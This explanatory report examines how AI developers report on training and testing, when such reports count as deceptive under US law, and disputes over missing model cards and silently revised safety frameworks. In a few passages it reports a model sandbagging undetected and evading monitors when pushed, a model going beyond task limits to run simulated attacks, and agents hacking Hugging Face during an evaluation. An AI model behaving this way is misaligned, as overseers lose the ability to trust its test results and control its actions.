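# Whether AI developers can be held accountable for misreporting how a released model was trained and tested

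## What do AI developers report about a new model, and when is a report false?

An AI developer is a company that builds large AI models, such as the ones behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. When it releases a new model, it publishes documents about the data the model learned from, the tests the company ran, the dangers it looked for and the protections it added. Outsiders can use the model, but they cannot inspect the training data and can repeat only some of the tests, so customers, investors and governments mostly have to rely on what the company reports. Whether anyone can hold the company accountable for a false report depends a good deal on exactly what it said.

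### From training data to launch

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, divides the making of a chatbot into stages. Developers first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out harmful content. Next, in pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and gradually learns the patterns in them. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, a "base model", has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant.

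Post-training changes that. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can confirm are correct, as in mathematics. They alternate this training with evaluations, which test what the model can do or how it behaves, until they are satisfied with the results. Then they build the model into a product. GPT-5 was a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Measures that limit harm are called safeguards, and they include these filters, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring, and limits on who gets access.

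Because of these stages, "the model" can mean several things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products with identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in sensitive fields such as biology and is directly available only to vetted users. Anthropic also saves "snapshots" during training and tests a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Readers need to know which version each test result comes from.

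The documents roughly follow the stages. Developers that sell in the European Union publish a summary of training content, which interests copyright holders and regulators most. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a seven-page form, partly made up of tick-boxes. OpenAI reports in it that the training data included more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. It names Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and its own web crawler as sources, and says it also used data from users of its products and synthetic data generated by other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is far longer, but it has only one sentence on where the data came from, which names no source.

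A system card, or model card, is the main document at release. It describes a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards, and it can also serve as the transparency report that California's and New York's new AI laws require. Anthropic's is over 200 pages long. Researchers, journalists and the technical staff of business customers read these cards, while ordinary users are more likely to see the launch page or an advertisement. Developers other than the leading companies publish less detailed cards. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. Nearly all the models had a card, but only about three quarters of the cards had any fields on safety, and these fields often contained a general warning that the model "may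 generate harmful content" without describing the tests behind it.

Many of the numbers in a card come from benchmarks, which are standard evaluations used to compare models. Public leaderboards rank models by their benchmark scores. Business customers look at these scores when choosing a model, and regulators and scientists look at them too. Investors also have reason to, because a model's rank can affect how much its maker is worth.

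An AI company bases its launch decisions on a safety framework, a standing set of rules for which risks it tests, what results trigger safeguards and who decides on release. Regulators and auditors consult the framework to see what the company has promised. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which meant safeguards even for use inside the company. Under its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. It released the public version with its existing biological safeguards. Between releases, Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover all its models together.

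### Five ways a report can fail

The simplest failure is a false statement, such as a company announcing that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests when the real figure was 90%. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive business practices, defines a misrepresentation as "an express or implied statement contrary to fact" in a policy statement that lawyers still use (FTC, 1983). Under its test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that matters, whether or not the company intended to mislead. An honest mistake therefore counts as a false statement too. For example, on September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the original runs. The change log at the top of the model's card records the correction.

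Now suppose the 99% is accurate, but the company tested only in English and knows that the rate falls to 60% in other languages. Leaving that out makes the claim a half-truth. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation v. Moab Partners, L.P.*, a case about how the investor-fraud rule treats such omissions, Sotomayor (2024) wrote for a unanimous US Supreme Court that half-truths "state the truth only so far as it goes" (quoted in Mondaq, 2024).

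A company that publishes nothing at all about refusals has made an omission. According to JD Supra, the court held that the investor-fraud rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. In Sotomayor's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake makes an omission by saying nothing about it, and tells a half-truth by telling the parents about "dessert". The FTC likewise does not treat every omission as deceptive, even where consumers would benefit from the information. But it holds that selling a product implies that the product is fit for its purpose, so a seller who keeps quiet about a serious defect may still deceive. Still, unless a law requires disclosure, a company that reports little can be held accountable for less than one that reports a lot and gets some of it wrong.

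A company can break a promise that was sincere when it was made. For example, it may write that outsiders will test every model before release, mean it, and skip the step a year later. Safety frameworks consist largely of such commitments, and companies can rewrite them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By a strict standard, a reader of the companies' own accounts of the revisions could not have identified 64% of the material changes. The figure was 30% by a lenient standard, which only required a company to name the commitment or its general type, not explain how it changed. An AI model did the first round of coding and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Even if they are off, there is a legal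 difficulty, because a company that deletes a promise before acting against it has arguably not broken it.

The last case is an honest judgement that turns out to be wrong. For example, a company might conclude after careful testing that its model cannot help anyone design a new pathogen, and somebody might later show that it can. The FTC generally does not act against correctly stated opinions if consumers understand their source and limits. It will act if the company did not honestly hold the opinion, if it misrepresented the basis for it, or if the audience reasonably took it as a statement of fact. An investigator therefore has to find out what the company knew to tell an honest error from a dishonest claim, and a system card rarely contains enough information to determine that.

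A false statement must also be material, meaning important enough to affect the decision of the person it addresses. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are claims that significantly involve health or safety. A slightly wrong score on an obscure benchmark probably wouldn't affect anyone's decision, but the same error on HealthBench might affect a hospital's. The FTC also considers what the audience knows. It judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, and by that reasoning a sentence might be acceptable in a technical card but not in an advertisement. An accurate card may not correct a false advertisement, just as accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline.

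Puffery is vague praise that courts treat as too general to be proved false. The FTC generally does not pursue exaggerations that ordinary consumers would not take seriously, but context can change this. In 1978 the agency refused to excuse a seller who had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase reinforced other, grossly exaggerated claims about it.

### Law, contract and reputation

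A company can be held accountable for its statements in three different ways. One is the law, which applies whether or not the company has agreed to anything. Agencies such as the FTC and state attorneys general (the states' chief law officers) can bring cases, and investors can sue over false or half-true statements. Newer laws in California, New York and the European Union add AI-specific duties.

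A contract binds only the parties who made it. A hospital buying a chatbot could insist on a clause stating that outside experts had tested the model. If they had not, the seller would be in breach, and the hospital would not need to prove that anyone intended to deceive it. Few buyers have the bargaining power to get such a clause. A model card, as Chae and colleagues point out, passes on information but does not allocate responsibility between the developer and those who build on the model. Licences and use policies can allocate responsibility, although use policies mainly restrict the user.

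Concern for reputation can deter false claims without a court. The FTC reasoned in 1983 that sellers have little incentive to lie about cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, since the sellers want repeat business. This holds for some qualities of a chatbot, such as its writing, which a subscriber can judge within a day. But users can't tell from a chat window whether the training data was licensed or whether a biologist ever tested the model, so the market punishes false claims least where outsiders depend most on the developer's report. Few people check benchmark scores either, though these should be easier to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement,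 their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases, though differences in test settings can produce such gaps without any dishonesty.

### Four statements

The wording of a false report heavily affects how easily anyone can catch it. The following four statements are invented, but a company might put similar ones on a launch page. They vary in how easy they would be to catch if false.

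The claim that a model was **"trained only on licensed data"** is easy to refute in principle, because one unlicensed collection in the training data makes it false. OpenAI could hardly make this claim about GPT-6 Astra after listing Common Crawl and its own crawler among the sources. The meaning of "licensed" is less clear. When the form asked whether OpenAI had concluded commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders, the company ticked "Other" instead of "Yes" or "No" and explained that it enters broad partnerships that may include access to archives. A company could also train on synthetic text from an older model that had learned from unlicensed pages. It might then defend the claim as literally true, while a publisher whose pages went into the older model would call it a half-truth.

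The claim **"scored second on a public leaderboard"** is false if the leaderboard showed a different rank on the date in question, which anyone with an archived copy can check. It is harder to check whether the second-place entry was the model customers get. A company that submitted a specially tuned version would have misled people about its product even though it reported the rank accurately. Repeating the test may not settle the matter, because 96.5% of reported results lack at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, according to Reuel and colleagues.

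The statement **"Outside experts tested this model for biological risk before release"** is false if the testers were employees, if they tested only its predecessor, or if they began after the launch. Its accuracy can also depend on which version "this model" refers to. OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested pre-release versions of GPT-6 Astra, including a helpful-only one. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which Anthropic calls representative. Testing helpful-only versions makes sense because refusals can hide a model's capabilities, and both companies disclose the practice. But Anthropic's summary of its risk findings states that all the evaluations "in this section" used the final snapshot. That is accurate only if "section" means something narrower than the chapter, which includes the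 expert tests.

The statement also leaves out what the experts found. Two of the chemistry experts who tried Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero on a scale of 0 to 4. A company could report only the zero without making a false statement.

Hardly any fact could contradict the claim **"our safest model yet"**, because there is no single scale of safety. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 resisted hidden malicious instructions better than any earlier Claude model on one outside benchmark, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models had. On overall misaligned behaviour, it was slightly worse than one predecessor, Claude Opus 5, and better than another, Mythos 5. A developer can choose which of these measures to cite on its launch page. OpenAI made a narrower claim when it called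 GPT-6 Astra its "most robust frontier model to date" across two named sets of tests for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. That claim would be false if an older OpenAI model had better scores on those tests. The Filipino edition of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, makes a much broader claim, presenting the model as the smartest and most aligned in the world. But "aligned", which roughly means that a model behaves as people intend, has no agreed scale either.

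"Our safest model yet" could still be false in one way, if the company did not honestly hold that opinion. This would be the case if its own safety staff had concluded before launch that the previous model was safer overall, and the executives who approved the slogan knew it. The FTC's exception for opinions would then no longer protect the company. The evidence would be in internal messages, since no test of the model could show what the executives knew.

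## How much testing is expected before a chatbot is released?

No law in the United States or the European Union sets a minimum number of days or tests for a chatbot before release. The EU's AI Act does require developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them for risks, and California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer that tests for three days and reports three days of testing has not misreported anything, but it would if it claimed or implied that it had done more.

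### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days with the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Some testers got less than a week, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one of them calling the hurry "reckless". The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

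They also criticised how OpenAI used the time. Testers can assess how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon by fine-tuning it, or training it further on specialised material, to bring out abilities that ordinary questions might miss. OpenAI had committed to tests of this kind, but reportedly ran them only on older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini, for instance, included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for anything newer. A former technical employee criticised the company for testing "checkpoints", or snapshots saved during training, instead of the models it then released.

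OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard requires fine-tuning, and maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Automation does speed up some testing, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but it helps less when a biologist has to work through an experiment with the model step by step. And nobody outside the company could confirm that the checkpoints were nearly identical without having both versions.

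A similar complaint surfaced in September 2026. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times had seen company emails and reported that OpenAI executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. Staff had raised security concerns months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at the time, so hurried testing can be dangerous as well as less reliable.

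### What companies now report about their testing

The system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026 contain hundreds of results but little about how long testing took. In its section on external testing of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it ran most of the evaluations itself. Outsiders tested versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and their findings contributed to the decision to launch. The section doesn't give the number of testers or how many days they had. The opening safety overview in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra refers to "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" without giving a duration.

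Readers can sometimes work out an upper limit on testing time from published dates. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the two products' knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest information the model learned from, and it published the card on September 1. The finished model cannot have existed before June, so testing of the final version took at most three months. The rest of the training also had to fit into those months. Anthropic could have started testing earlier snapshots sooner, but those snapshots were not the model it released.

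The cards give more detail about who the outside testers were. METR, a third-party evaluator, examined how far Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's assessment that the risk was low. At least four outside organisations tested GPT-6 Astra, including SecureBio and Gray Swan, a security company that attacked the model with hidden malicious instructions. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* names two more, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute found that the model sometimes went beyond its task even when the testers had spelled out the limits, and that in some of these cases it carried out simulated attacks on software suppliers. Outside testing is therefore not only for show, since OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed that result.

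Outside testers must accept OpenAI's terms, which the company described in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). By default, testers get the model that the public will get. If a test calls for more, OpenAI may provide early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards, or the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). The company offers to pay all testers, although some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

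One of the contract excerpts that OpenAI attached makes output confidential if it comes from a version that the public cannot yet use. OpenAI does not release its helpful-only versions to the public, so results from them could stay confidential long after the launch. Another excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and allows disclosures required by law or court order. OpenAI has approved several publications, including METR's report on GPT-5, but a tester who thought that a system card misdescribed confidential results might need the company's permission to say so in public.

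### Why days are a poor measure

Suppose two companies each test a model for ten days. One has five employees type questions into a chat window. The other removes the safeguards, fine-tunes the model on biology papers, connects it to laboratory software and pays specialists to try to misuse it. Both can report "ten days of safety testing" in their model cards, but only the second has learned much about what a determined criminal could do with the model.

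A developer can also run many tests without covering the right risks. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is useful evidence about how Astra behaves when coding, but it shows almost nothing about how Astra would respond to a suicidal teenager, which OpenAI had to test separately.

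Results also depend on whether the safeguards were on. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the filters that surround it in ChatGPT, which shows what could happen if somebody got past them. It ran its tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place, which comes closer to what those users encounter. Both choices make sense, but a reader could mistakenly compare numbers from the two setups.

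The effort behind an attack can change a score even more. In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI gives an attacker several attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. If a model has a 99% chance of withstanding any single attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of withstanding *n* attempts is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for ten attempts and 37% for a hundred. A company could accurately report either 99% or 37% for the same model. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and a model that resists one trick may also resist similar ones, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

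Extra days of testing help even less if the model can hide its abilities by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call "sandbagging". When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without being caught. This doesn't show that it sandbags without being pushed, but a low score on a dangerous ability is now weaker evidence that the model lacks that ability than it was with older models. Outside testers can look for signs of sandbagging if they have access to the chain of thought, though OpenAI also found that Astra reveals less in its reasoning than its predecessor did.

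"Outside assessment" can mean that outsiders reviewed a developer's tests, not that they ran their own. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. The review lasted several weeks and led to changes in the final experiment. It was probably more useful than a rushed attempt to repeat the experiment. But a company could truthfully advertise such a review as weeks of outside assessment, even though no outsider had run any tests.

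### When the released version is not the tested one

A change after testing can make an accurate report misleading. For example, suppose a company tests its chatbot with 1,000 dangerous requests, and the chatbot refuses 990 of them. Pilot customers then complain that it also refuses harmless questions about medicines, so engineers train it to be more helpful. The company releases the retrained chatbot with a model card that says, "In pre-release testing, the model refused 99% of dangerous requests."

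That sentence is true, but the new version might refuse only 940 of the 1,000 requests if someone repeated the test on it. Customers would then be using a chatbot that gives dangerous answers to 60 in 1,000 such requests, six times as many as the 10 the card suggests.

The company may not know about the 94%, since it never repeated the test, but it knows that it changed the behaviour the 99% measures. Even without intent to mislead, the sentence could be deceptive under the FTC's test if customers reasonably took it to describe the product they were buying. The company could fix this by adding that it tested a version from early May and has since trained the model to refuse less. Sending the same 1,000 requests to the new version would be better, and would probably take no more than a few hours.

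A chatbot needs new tests after another round of training on refusals but not after a change to the chat window's colour scheme, and companies have to decide where to draw the line between the two. OpenAI appears to decide case by case. GPT-5.5 Pro is a setting of GPT-5.5 that uses more computing power. According to an unsigned summary on the website 4o4-ai, OpenAI tests it separately only where the extra power could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed, and otherwise relies on tests of the ordinary GPT-5.5. This is reasonable as long as the company guesses correctly which risks grow with computing power, but outsiders can't easily check the guess.

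Models and products also change after launch. OpenAI notes that the scores it publishes at launch are for the versions it tested at the time, and that it may use later versions of older models for comparison. On September 29, 26 days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An always-on agent has more opportunities to do damage than a chatbot that waits for questions, even if the weights are identical. OpenAI dated the addition in a change log, so readers can see which product the original tests covered. A company that left its old card unchanged could lead customers to apply the results to a product that nobody had tested.

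### The US government's 30-day preview

The closest thing to a federal rule on testing before release is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Under the order, government agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". TechTarget reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

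Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the 30 days are a maximum period of access, not a waiting period. They also end when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, which may happen some time before the public launch. A company could offer five days, or none, without breaking any rule. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models, so the government cannot use it to block or delay a launch or to demand changes to a model.

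Its scope is also narrow. The classified tests cover hacking, so a model could complete the process without any government expert checking whether it helps with biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and the review might be too short to find the risks. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported that by June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for review and the White House was urging Meta to join them.

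The agencies had until August 1 to work out the details. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. The White House had still not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

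There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. But the secrecy makes claims about government testing hard to check. A developer could truthfully say "The US government reviewed our model before release" after a brief test of hacking alone, and customers might take it as a general approval. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the lack of any public definition of a covered model. It also objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and proposed using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres could work with classified tests, and they would have no stake in the result because they do not depend on AI companies for money.

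The government has pressured developers in other ways. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government had also blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Neither step relied on the 30-day preview. Given such measures, a company may find it risky to refuse a voluntary review.

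The US government has also influenced which outsiders test a model. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British testers before release, which caused concern in the British government. The administration then reversed its request, according to an October 11 Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A short list of outside testers in a system card may therefore reflect a government's wishes as well as the company's choices.

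The American testers may also not be independent. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If political staff can influence the testers, a favourable government review is weaker evidence that a model is safe.

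In late September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord with the White House in which they promised internal controls, outside audits and review by a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on December 3, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies did not agree on a deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could release a model in January and truthfully say that it had hired an outside auditor,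 even if the auditor had not yet examined anything.

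## How have AI companies argued over what they should disclose?

Before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, American AI companies published safety reports mainly because they had promised to. In July 2023, Google and other leading developers told the White House that they would publish a report on every major release more powerful than the best existing models, including its safety evaluations, its limitations and attempts to make it misbehave. That October, Google accepted a similar clause in a voluntary code of the G7, a group of rich democracies, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) recount in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

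In May 2024, Google, OpenAI, xAI and 13 other organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to report publicly what their models can and cannot do, and to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders help assess the risks. The text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets no deadline for these reports and applies only to "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. In 2025, companies relied on both the lack of a deadline and the restriction to frontier models.

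### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card, and advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini gave a different explanation, calling the release "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

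Google released its six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 16. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager" because it lacked key safety results, such as details of attempts to make the model give instructions for biological weapons. He suspected that Google either had not finished its safety testing or was holding back the results until the full release. Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments, and promised a longer technical report with the final version, as Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. That report appeared in late June.

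The argument about outside testing lasted longer. The first card mentioned no outside testers. On April 28, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them, and it would not tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. In August, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 UK lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". They asked the company to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their work, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*.

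Google answered that it was keeping its Seoul commitments. It said its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI" as part of development, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. But it also told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the March 25 release. Without that second statement, the first would have been close to a half-truth, because readers would probably have assumed that the institute tested the model before its release.

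Google can more easily defend the late release of its model card, because the Seoul text sets no deadline. PauseAI argues only that the delay violated the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment. It considers Google's refusal to say whether governments were involved an explicit violation. This complaint is stronger, because reporters had asked Google directly and it took months to answer.

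### OpenAI's GPT-4.1

While Google's card was still missing, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, and published no system card for it. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch story that AllSides (2025) excerpted. OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also argued that the model added no new types of input or output, such as sound.

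If OpenAI was right, neither the White House pledge nor the Seoul commitments covered GPT-4.1. But at launch, OpenAI was partly comparing GPT-4.1 with o3 and o4-mini, which customers could not use until April 16. OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and its tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though not enough to prevent a release. Kahn and Nolan point out that without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1's risks were high enough to prevent its release.

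One sensible reason to exempt minor models is that a company would otherwise have to write a long report for every small update. But OpenAI decided for itself whether the exemption applied, and it also held the test results that might have shown that it didn't. When OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it opened a "Safety Evaluations Hub", a web page where it promised to publish internal evaluation results more often. A page of scores is useful, but a system card also describes the tests and explains why the company thought the model safe enough to release.

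### xAI's Grok 4

In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. The company claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

This time, researchers at rival companies complained publicly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek customarily publish cards, Futurism reported. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's failure to publish one for Grok 4 "reckless" and a break with industry best practices. OpenAI had itself declined to publish a card for GPT-4.1 three months earlier, but it had argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI could not easily make that argument about Grok 4, which it promoted as state of the art. xAI had also promised to report on frontier models when it signed the Seoul commitments.

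xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date August 20, more than a month after the launch. The company's safety framework, the Risk Management Framework, has the same date. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the card as xAI's first and argues that the framework does very little to reduce risk.

xAI has continued to publish cards since then, although their emphasis varies. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI says the card's primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. Willison (2025) noted on his blog that Google had a card ready on the day it launched Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. California had already passed SB 53, so it is hard to tell whether public criticism or the coming law did more to change Google's practice.

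A model card published on time can still contain little information. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, for instance, refers readers to the previous version's card for the model's acceptable uses and more on its limitations.

### Promises that change without notice

Outsiders are much less likely to notice that a company has rewritten an old promise than that a card is missing on launch day. In the same week that it released GPT-4.1, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. In the changelog, it disclosed that it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones. But none of the changelog's twelve items mentioned that OpenAI had removed its promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" and kept only a clause that lets it decide whether to use outside evaluators.

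Zhu found this change in the research for *Silent Revision*, which began by collecting 43 versions of safety frameworks from twelve developers, along with each company's own account of what it had changed, such as a changelog or a blog post. The study then matched each commitment in an old version with its counterpart in the next. A change counted as material if it altered any of six things:

- what the commitment covers
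- what triggers it
- who has to act
- how binding it is
- what the company will disclose
- what happens as a result

Zhu classified every material change by what someone who read only the company's account would learn. A change was "announced" if the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction, "partially announced" if the account named the commitment or its general type but left out how it changed, and "silent" otherwise.

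Companies had published accounts of their revisions for eight of the twelve pairs of versions. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which companies had announced 140, partially announced 134 and made 118 silently. The strict rate of silent changes, 64% (252 of 392), counts partial announcements as silent, and the lenient rate, 30%, does not. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which had published no account of its revisions.

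The strict rate ranged from 48% for one of Google DeepMind's revisions to 86% for Microsoft's. Anthropic published redlines (copies with every edit marked) for five revisions, but not for its largest, version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. That revision made 86 material changes, 58 of them silent by the strict standard.

Some companies replaced a file without giving it a new version number. Meta did this in March 2025, deleting the words "match or" from the description of which models its framework covers. After the change, the framework covered only models that exceeded the capabilities of existing frontier models, not those that matched them.

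By the strict standard, 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. By the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. This suggests that companies usually mention the general area of a commitment they weaken, but are less likely to explain the change than when they strengthen one.

The lenient rate is the less reliable of the two main results. After AI models repeated the coding, Zhu re-examined 249 disputed classifications. This and a later review lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. When two other AI models classified a sample of the changes, their agreement with Zhu on which ones the companies had announced fell below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. All of these models were versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study.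 The strict rate is 49% if one counts whole sections instead of single commitments.

Zhu also has no figures for other industries, so 64% might be normal for corporate policies. A silent change doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide it, since changelog writers may describe only what they consider important. And because the study compares documents with one another, it cannot show whether a company kept the promises that remained.

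Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification when it materially modifies its framework, but the developer can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed.

### What the indexes measure

Several organisations score AI companies on their openness or safety. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a recurring academic survey, checks whether developers disclose particular categories of information. According to Zhu, its editions show an improvement at first and then a decline. The index shows what a company leaves out, but it does not check whether the disclosed information is accurate, so a company could score well with a detailed report that contained false numbers. It also does not measure whether a company tells readers when it revises a document.

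The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broader AI Safety Index. In July 2026, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades. The institute concluded that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models became more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades reflect the institute's view of good safety practice, so a company that honestly described weak safeguards could still receive a poor grade.

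### The case for saying less

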